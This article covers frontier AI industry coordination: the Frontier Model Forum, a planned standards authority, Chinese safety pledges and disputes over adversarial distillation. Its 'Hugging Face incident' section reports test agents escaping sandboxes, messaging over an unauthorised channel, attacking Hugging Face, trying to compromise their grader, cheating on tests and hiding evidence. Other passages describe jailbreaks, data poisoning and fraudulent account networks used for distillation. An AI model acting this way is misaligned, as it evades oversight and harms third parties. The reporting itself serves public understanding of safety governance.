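# Industry coordination on frontier AI and the argument from competition with China

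## The companies, their rivalry and the two governments

Industry coordination on frontier AI is cooperation among the companies that build the most capable AI models. The companies are rivals, but since 2023 several have funded a joint non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), to work on the safety of these models, and since September 2026 some of their leaders have called for the industry to slow down together. Much of the debate about whether to slow down concerns China. In its basic form, the China argument is that American or allied companies should build AI first because China would otherwise take the lead. Executives have variously used it to call for lighter regulation, tighter limits on chip sales, faster building, and a slowdown that depends on what Chinese developers do.

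### Who builds frontier models

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The term usually covers six American companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Google develops Gemini in its DeepMind laboratory. Meta, which owns Facebook, and Microsoft, a long-standing investor in OpenAI, also have their own models. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX.

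The order among the six can change within weeks. In September 2026, the commentator Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that the others would struggle to catch up. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claims that the last ranks first on an outside index of coding ability, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at about the same time. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi called it the latest frontier model but kept using an Anthropic model for most of his own work.

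China's best-known AI developers are DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou; the e-commerce group Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models; and the start-ups Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax. Several large technology companies, including ByteDance and Tencent, also train models. DeepSeek became famous abroad in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. The release unsettled stock markets around the world.

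The frontier is harder to define than such lists suggest. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the announcement by the four founding companies, defines frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition excludes every existing model. The definition matters because whoever sets it also decides which companies a safety standard would bind.

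### Training, copying and self-improvement

All these companies train the same kind of model, a set of billions of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers. In the first phase, pretraining, the model predicts the next word in a text, and software compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. The software repeats this an enormous number of times. Later phases reward the model for useful answers and solved problems.

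Compute is the calculating power that frontier AI requires. It comes from many thousands of specialised chips, most designed by the American company Nvidia, running in data centres for weeks or months. Chips are physical goods that few firms can make, so governments can restrict trade in them. Since 2022, the United States has applied export controls to China, which limit sales of advanced chips, chip-making equipment and related services.

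Training produces a large file of weights, the model's trained parameters, which American and Chinese companies tend to treat differently. Most American developers keep the file secret and sell access to the model, with customers sending questions to the company's servers and getting answers back. Most Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Meta has been the main American exception, with its open-weight Llama models. A company with a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but a company that has published its weights cannot take them back. Open-weight models are also cheap competition for companies that sell access. American firms have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure expecting customers to pay for access, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying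 in China*, a Bloomberg report published by Hindustan Times.

Keeping the weights secret does not fully protect a model, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. Training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher", is called distillation. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own products. It is called adversarial when it breaks the terms set by the teacher's owner. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of adversarial distillation, though the American companies have not yet shown how much of China's progress depends on it.

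The recent calls to slow down stem from concern about recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build more capable AI systems that then do the same. A limited version already exists. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the full version, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement, does not exist yet, but he thinks it may be possible in the near future. According to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*, he worries that each generation would arrive faster than the last, until people could no longer study one model before the next appeared.

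### Three rivalries

"The AI race" can mean a contest between companies, between states or between armed forces. These contests overlap, but losing one does not necessarily mean losing the others.

Companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and an American developer's nearest rival is usually another American developer. Amodei says the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic told investors before its listing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", a warning that would apply even if all its competitors were American. Chinese companies add pressure on price. Pinterest and Airbnb have both tried Chinese-built models and cited lower running costs, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*. This competition hurts American developers such as OpenAI but benefits American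 companies that use the models, such as Pinterest.

The rivalry between states concerns national wealth, influence and control over supply. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes how Washington and Beijing compete over models, chips and supply chains and court partners in Southeast Asia, while also looking for ways to manage the risks. President Trump has been reluctant to let safety policy interfere with this competition. Newsday reported that in May 2026 he postponed signing an order on AI oversight because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead. The order he signed on 2 June lets federal officials vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees. When Amodei and others called for a slower pace in September, Trump refused, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

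Beijing also responded coldly to the proposal. Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, but the longer passage he quotes is from the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, which described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and keep the country out of global governance. The passage is good evidence of the official line but weaker evidence of what Xi said. Neither government simply adopted the position of its country's companies, and the American companies were asking for more restraint than the president would accept.

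Military rivalry is narrower and concerns what armed forces and intelligence services can do with AI. In a February 2025 interview, Amodei gave the examples of controlling drone swarms and analysing intelligence. He also described what he saw as a trap. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* quotes him as saying that if the two countries were level, each would have to worry about what the other was building and about being dominated with it, and neither could risk slowing down for safety. The trap depends on military rivalry, because a government that fears defeat has a strong reason to skip precautions but may have little reason to care if one of its companies loses revenue to a cheaper model. Sales figures and coding benchmarks are poor guides to that danger because they do not measure what an army has put into use.

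The dispute over distillation mixes commercial, diplomatic and security concerns. US officials have estimated that distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit, according to one unnamed person cited by Bloomberg. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Chinese officials have threatened "countermeasures" if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models, which makes this a dispute between states as well. The American companies also argue that foreign adversaries could use distillation to make models without the safeguards that stop a user from, say, creating a deadly pathogen. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the estimate of lost profit does not support the claim about pathogens.

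### Four kinds of coordination

"Coordination" covers just as much ground. Rival developers can exchange information, set common standards, pay for joint research, or agree to hold back.

Sharing information is the least demanding way for the companies to coordinate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share data on adversarial distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, much as cybersecurity firms warn one another about attacks. Each has a selfish reason to take part. The obstacle is that the companies are unsure what antitrust law allows rivals to tell each other.

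Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would turn their public safety promises into practical benchmarks, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects this kind of industry-wide coordination and wants each company to answer for its own products. Some in the industry also fear that the new body would become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The fear seems reasonable, because the three companies that would write the first rules all sell closed models. But the same report gives a less self-interested reason for their going ahead alone: White House officials told them to agree among themselves before the government did any more.

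Joint research was among the founding aims of the FMF. In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives partial protection to companies that do research together, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in an analysis of the slowdown proposals. Secrecy is probably a harder problem than the law, because understanding how a model goes wrong often requires knowing how its developer built it, and developers guard that knowledge closely.

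An agreement to hold back differs from all of these because the companies would be promising one another to do less of what they compete at. A court may see it as an agreement to restrict output, which Holland & Knight considers far riskier than investing together in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Such an agreement also requires sacrifice and is hard to verify. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" given how close the American laboratories are to one another. Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the delayed training run, so outsiders can't confirm that the company moved it. A rival deciding whether to slow down in return would have the same problem.

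Two other ways to slow development involve no agreement between competitors. A company can act alone, as Anthropic did with the six-week delay and its promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access, or a legislature can bind everyone by law. Reports of "the call to slow down" often mix these with the agreement among companies, though neither carries the same antitrust risk.

### The Hugging Face incident

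Before the summer of 2026, the companies cooperated mostly on information sharing, standards and research. After an accident at OpenAI, holding back became the main topic of discussion.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but the agents got out and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents also tried to compromise the software that was grading them. According to Holland & Knight, roughly 95 per cent ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

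OpenAI (2026) published a disclosure on 21 July and brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour. The reports that followed on 26 August found that agents had cheated on the tests and tried to hide or erase the evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026). Some agents had run experiments that lowered their own chances of success but helped the group. OpenAI paused part of its training and its work on the next Astra model.

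Holland & Knight calls this the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. Amodei has acknowledged "similar, though less serious" incidents at Anthropic. He said the attack and recursive self-improvement persuaded him that the industry had to slow down. He also predicted that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported. The incident gives some grounds for worry about such a swarm, but the timetable is Amodei's own estimate.

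### Timeline

- July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1.
- April 2026: Bloomberg reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are sharing information on distillation through the Forum.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier", his first essay calling for a slower pace.
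- 29 September 2026: Six technology executives sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei publishes his second essay, with principles for legislation and news of Anthropic's training delay.

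## What the industry bodies do

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) grew out of voluntary safety commitments that seven companies made to the White House on 21 July 2023. One of these was to create or join a forum for developing shared standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the FMF five days later. Amazon and Meta, which had made the same commitments, joined on 20 May 2024, according to the news list in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*.

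The FMF still had the same six members in June 2026, when its executive director listed them for a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. xAI is not one of them. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, said the FMF works with the six firms to "collectively address large-scale risks to public safety and security".

### Who runs the FMF and who pays for it

To join the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, document a record of safety work, and intend to contribute, according to the forum's *Annual Report* (2025). For membership decisions, the FMF has replaced its founders' unworkable definition of a frontier model with the one in its *Our mission*, under which a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least twelve months. A developer some months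 behind the leaders can therefore still qualify.

The FMF is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. Such organisations may lobby, but the FMF has a policy against it. Chris Meserole reports to an operating board with one representative from each member, and most of the six representatives hold policy or public-affairs jobs at their companies. The founders also promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds in their launch text, Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, but the FMF's current description of its governance doesn't mention one. According to the published structure, then, only the companies oversee the FMF.

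Members' fees pay for the FMF's work. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and somewhat more than half of its spending went on programmes. The same companies spend far more on data centres. The FMF's revenue can pay for only a small staff, and it relies on its members' employees for much of its technical expertise.

### The information-sharing agreement

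The FMF's most unusual product is a private channel through which rival companies warn one another about dangers in their models. It took about a year to prepare. The companies' experts and lawyers worked with the FMF to settle what competitors could tell each other and what legal protection they would need, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In trial runs, the FMF alerted researchers at the other companies to several jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model past its safeguards) that Anthropic had published, and to OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

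All the members signed in March 2025. The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. Besides jailbreaks they include data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission. A company might pass on the identity of a suspected attacker, or the technical traces that an attack leaves.
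- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone to make a biological or chemical weapon, attacking computer systems, or acting without human control.

The FMF chose a narrow scope for the agreement. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the FMF's fullest account of the agreement, argues that a short list of serious risks brings together the teams who build the defences, whereas an open-ended list would overwhelm them with reports they cannot use. The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with a warning to nine uses, including improving safeguards, designing safety tests, preparing for incidents and creating training data to close a known safety gap. All nine concern safety or security, so a company may not use a rival's warning just to make its own product more capable.

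Judging by the published rules, companies share a finding roughly as follows. If engineers at one company find a jailbreak that also works on rivals' models, they check that it belongs to one of the three categories, and the company decides whether to share it. If the company shares it, the information passes through the FMF's confidential channel, which has legal and technical protections for trade secrets and antitrust compliance. The other companies can then test and repair their own models, within the nine uses.

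Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, complained that very few details about how the sharing works were public. The FMF has since published the permitted uses but little about the procedure. In an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, one participant who welcomed the FMF could not find out whether or how it would enforce the agreement, because the full text is not public. For the same reason, outsiders cannot tell how soon a company should report a flaw, whether every member sees every warning, or what would happen to a member that misused a warning.

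The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that in the first year members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF had also used the shared material to write guidance and build test sets for "dual-use" prompts, meaning questions about biology or computer security that a researcher and an attacker might both ask. By May it was claiming "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. Neither account gives the number of warnings exchanged or describes a flaw that one company fixed because another had reported it, so the FMF's own statements are the only evidence that the channel has improved safety.

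The FMF wants to open the arrangement to non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. In February it was planning a pilot, and in May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement.

A larger version of the agreement would still leave governments out unless a company chose to brief them. The FMF distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and voluntary, from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a specific event, usually because the law requires it. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face involved both hacking and autonomous action, so it falls within the agreement's list of concerns. But because the agreement is voluntary, it gave OpenAI no evident duty to warn the other members, and it could not give anyone outside the FMF a right to know.

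### Reports, ratings and grants

The FMF publishes most of its other work. By the end of July 2026 it had issued 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports. The reports deal mainly with frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' written policies for handling the most severe risks from their models. To write a framework, a developer has to decide which risks to cover and at what level of capability they become serious. It then tests its models against those thresholds, adds safeguards if a model reaches one, and may ask outsiders to check its work. In 2025 the FMF published a report on each of these tasks, and in February 2026 it added one on advanced cyber risks.

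The reports help companies that have never written a framework, and they give outsiders a common vocabulary for comparing existing ones. Six competitors also had to accept them. A May 2025 brief on biology describes an emerging consensus on when a model's abilities "may require" further assessment or stronger safeguards, wording that leaves much to each company's discretion.

A more exact product followed in November 2026. Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a common scale for judging how dangerous a successful jailbreak is. Companies had been rating the same jailbreak differently, which made it hard to compare findings or decide which to fix first. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains the method. An assessor gives a jailbreak from zero to three points on each of four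 questions:

1. How much does it add to what an attacker could already do?
2. How many kinds of attack does it open up?
3. How easy is it to use?
4. How easy is it to discover?

The first two scores measure severity and the others likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. The first score carries the most weight and limits how much the others can change the rating. For example, a jailbreak that helps an attacker flood a website with traffic may score zero on this first measure because anyone can already buy that service on the black market. As publicly available tools improve, the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than in 2026.

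The FMF has not yet shown that different assessors will give similar ratings. It is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then. Executives from five of the six members praised the scale in the announcement, which has no statement from Meta.

The FMF's grants come from the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund for independent research that began in late 2023. Contributors include the four founding companies, three philanthropies (Schmidt Sciences and the Packard and McGovern foundations) and the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. In its first round, the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients. In November 2025, it gave more than $5.2 million to another 11 for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. These rounds total a little over $9 million. The FMF says it has allocated more than $10 million, but it also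 mentions direct funding, which may account for the difference.

One grant helped the biosecurity group SecureBio build the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in laboratory work on viruses, many with photographs or microscope images. Another grant paid Nemesys Insights to develop about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. These grants are perhaps the clearest case of the companies paying for something that benefits everyone, since developers can use such tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold in their frameworks.

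The fund has become less independent, however. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran it at first, but in June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing down. The FMF, whose board consists of AI companies, then took over the fund, which supports research into how dangerous those companies' models are. The FMF plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to safety research.

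### Other bodies and the plan for a standards authority

Several other organisations bring AI companies together, generally with a wider membership and a less direct concern with the most capable models.

| Body | Members | Purpose | Output | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Safety and security of frontier models | Technical reports, private warnings, research grants | No published penalties |
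| Partnership on AI (2016) | Technology companies, universities, charities, media organisations | Responsible development and use of AI | Guidance, for example on synthetic media and the release of large models | None; guidance is voluntary |
| MLCommons (2020) | Chip makers, AI developers, universities | Measurement of AI systems | Speed tests (MLPerf) and a safety benchmark (AILuminate) | Controls the use of its benchmark names |
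| Coalition for Secure AI (2024) | Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and security firms, among others | Protection of AI systems against attack | Open-source tools and security guidance | None; guidance is voluntary |
| AI Alliance (2023) | IBM, Meta, universities, start-ups and others | Open models and open research | Shared tools and data, advocacy for openness | None |

Companies often belong to more than one of these bodies, so membership is weak evidence of what a company will support. Meta, for example, sits on the board of the FMF and co-founded the AI Alliance, which promotes the open release of models that some other FMF members regard as risky.

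None of the five can force a developer to delay a model or make it safer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a more ambitious body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). SAFA would set benchmarks for the companies' safety promises, support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting accidents and accredit auditors. The planners have not decided whether it should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of that work, but some of the planners doubt that it has enough resources, according to 李. The first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta and many developers of open models.

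The companies' model for SAFA is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American brokers. Most brokers have to belong to FINRA by law, a federal agency oversees it, and it can fine or expel them. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the laboratories first wanted federal oversight of their body too. They then decided to go ahead without it and hoped to start by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Without a law requiring membership, SAFA would lack the main source of FINRA's power, since a developer that disliked a ruling could leave.

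### Commitments by Chinese companies

China's nearest equivalent to the FMF is the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a much larger association. In December 2024 it organised safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous behaviour, assign staff to safety, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their practices, and support research on frontier risks. Many of these promises resemble earlier ones by Western companies.

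The two organisations have different relations with the state. A research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology plays a leading part in the AIIA, so the pledges it organises partly reflect what officials want. Companies may be more likely to keep these pledges than purely private promises, because the same ministry regulates their industry. The ministry's involvement also makes the pledges weaker evidence of what the companies would do by choice.

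A few Chinese developers have made promises alongside American ones. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, had 16 original signatories, of which Zhipu was the only one from mainland China. MiniMax and 01.AI, a Beijing start-up, signed later. The Seoul commitments go further than most industry pledges. They commit each company to publish a safety framework, define the risks it would consider intolerable, and refrain from developing or deploying a model if it cannot keep the risks below that level. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models have drawn the most attention abroad, signed the Chinese commitments but not the Seoul ones.

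American and Chinese developers have sometimes belonged to the same industry bodies. Alibaba, Google and Facebook were all on the founding board of MLCommons in 2020, where they cooperated on how to measure AI systems. Baidu joined the Partnership on AI in 2018 and left in 2020. The FMF is the main body for the safety of frontier models, and it has no Chinese member.

The FMF's published conditions for joining do not include nationality, and its definition of a frontier model could include models from a company that trails the leaders. A Chinese developer would face larger barriers in practice. Meserole told Congress that companies need clearer guidance on what they may share under export control and antitrust law. He also described attackers linked to China who use American models for hacking, and argued that foreign rivals who copy those models add to the danger. A Chinese developer that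 joined the FMF might receive warnings about its own conduct through the private channel. Yet a jailbreak or a method for making a pathogen works regardless of where the model comes from, and the FMF offers no regular way for an American company to tell a Chinese developer about a dangerous flaw in its open-weight model.

### Do industry bodies hold off regulation?

Critics usually say that industry bodies weaken the case for law by letting companies appear to govern themselves. 李 reports a milder version of this criticism, made about SAFA by a person who had worked with the FMF, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. Defenders reply that legislators cannot write good technical rules from scratch, and that industry bodies develop standards that laws can later adopt.

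SAFA's own history is the closest thing to a recent case of forestalled regulation. The White House considered a public-private regulator for AI and drafted an order. The plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, publicly opposed new oversight, and officials then left standards to the companies behind SAFA. The two executives' opposition, rather than SAFA, held up the plan. But if SAFA starts work, the White House will have an easy reason to keep leaving standards to the companies.

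The FMF does not lobby, but it answers government consultations, where it tends to recommend modest obligations. It wants authorities to define reportable incidents narrowly, consult the companies that would have to report, and avoid deadlines that leave no time for analysis. Meserole urged Congress to strengthen existing information channels rather than build entirely new ones. There are sound reasons for these recommendations, since a regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss the serious one, but they are also what one would expect from companies that will have to comply.

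California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, is evidence for the defenders. It requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework and explain how they have taken account of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law made a voluntary practice mandatory, and industry guidance can shape how companies comply. Industry guidance can also have influence through INCITS, an American committee for information technology standards, which has a draft standard on managing the risks of frontier AI.

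The FMF deserves only part of the credit for this, because it described and refined a practice that individual developers had started and governments had already encouraged. Anthropic published the first policy of this type in September 2023, and governments got other companies to promise frameworks at Seoul. The FMF published its first brief on what such frameworks should contain six months later.

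Self-regulation did not stop Australia from planning mandatory rules for frontier developers. After OpenAI agents got into an Australian government health website, the government called the company's disclosure inadequate. On 10 November 2026 it announced its plans, which Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out. Developers would have to maintain and publish safety frameworks, as the FMF's members already do voluntarily. They would also have to allow independent evaluation and notify the government rapidly of incidents, with significant penalties if they did not. Companies have so far made their own decisions about evaluation and notification.

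These are still proposals, with no draft bill, starting date or threshold for deciding which companies they cover. They also don't resolve the FMF's concern that companies will share less if what they disclose can be used against them. The announcement contained no limit on how the government could use information from incident reports, although a review published the same day recommended exploring protections for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.

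## Sharing information about the copying of models

The FMF also gives American developers a way to act together against Chinese competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use it to share information about adversarial distillation, the unauthorised training of rival models on their models' answers. Distillation takes customers from these companies as well as raising safety concerns, so they have a stronger commercial motive to share information about it than about most jailbreaks.

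### How adversarial distillation works

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese developer that wants to copy Claude's abilities has to get access through a middleman. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that run networks of fraudulent accounts and spread their customers' requests across them. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

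The developer then sends the model large numbers of questions about the skills it wants to copy. The reasoning behind an answer is often more useful than the answer, because a student model can learn how to work through similar problems from it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek gave Claude responses and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have produced them. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards when it trains its own model, and so copy some of the teacher model's judgement as well as its answers.

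After collecting the answers, the developer discards the poor ones and trains its model on the rest. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a small example in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The case comes from *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by NDTV.

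Alibaba had already done the expensive pretraining of that Qwen model before distillation improved it. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the student model's developer still needs a lot of computing power. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can reuse it many times.

### Detecting it with pooled data

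A single distillation request usually looks innocent. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning, which any customer might send. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other warning signs, including accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage.

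To find out who is behind the accounts, a developer compares internet addresses, payment methods and the technical data attached to each request. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot.

Distillers make detection harder by spreading their requests across several developers and cloud services. Suppose a reseller sends a third of its traffic to each of three companies. Each company may see too little to act on, but if they compare addresses and payment details, they can recognise the same network. Anthropic says industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms helped confirm some of its findings.

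Sharing information also saves time, which matters because distillers adapt fast. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

### The accusations

Microsoft and OpenAI began investigating DeepSeek soon after it released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI made its fullest accusation on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. OpenAI said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions with third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. In passages quoted by The News, OpenAI also said the employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on work by American laboratories.

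In its own report, published on 23 February, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, coding, computer use, vision |
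| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies on politically sensitive subjects |

DeepSeek, the company that worries Washington most, accounted for about one per cent of the exchanges. It could still have gained a good deal, since the Shanghai researchers needed only 10,750 examples for their experiment. The number of exchanges in a campaign is a poor measure of how much the student model improved.

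When Bloomberg reported on 6 April that companies were sharing information through the FMF, OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment, according to the version of the story in Hindustan Times. Anthropic had already said in its February report that it was passing technical indicators to other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, though it did not mention the FMF. Doubts about antitrust law limited what the companies shared. Nobody has published how many warnings they exchanged or named a campaign that the sharing stopped.

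The US government added its own accusation on 8 September. The National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) and the start-up StepFun had taken billions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

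### Replies from China and the charge of hypocrisy

The accused companies have left most of the public reply to their government. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo. China's Commerce Ministry answered the September advisory within a day. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and said the accusations were groundless. In the *Global Times* report *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) add that the agencies provided no evidence.

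Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told the US Commerce Department they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters, but they made no concrete commitments. Some Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its answers begins, which suggests they see some legal or political risk in the practice.

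The charge of hypocrisy has some merit. China's Commerce Ministry says many American companies have distilled Chinese models. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its own models, according to OpenAI's account in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. American developers also trained their models on books and websites, often without asking the authors, and have faced copyright suits over it.

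Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method, but objects that the Chinese companies got the answers by using false accounts and breaching its terms and regional restrictions. This distinction is reasonable and covers much of the conduct Anthropic describes. But it makes the model owner's terms of service the main test of what counts as an attack, and owners write those terms partly to keep competitors out. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and the Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that wants Congress to act, thinks existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably inadequate against organised campaigns.

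### Which harms the evidence supports

The companies and their supporters say that distillation takes their revenue, spreads models without safeguards and erodes America's lead. The evidence for each of these harms is weaker than the evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, which is now strong. Several American companies have independently reported the practice, three government agencies agree, and Reuters found Chinese researchers describing it openly in their papers.

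The main estimate of lost revenue is still the officials' figure of billions of dollars a year, which came without a published method. American developers probably do lose some business. Chen and Li cite data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, showing that Chinese models were used more than American ones in each of the 19 weeks up to early September. But customers may choose those models because they are cheap and have open weights. Estimating the loss from distillation would require knowing how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it, and how many customers would then have paid American prices.

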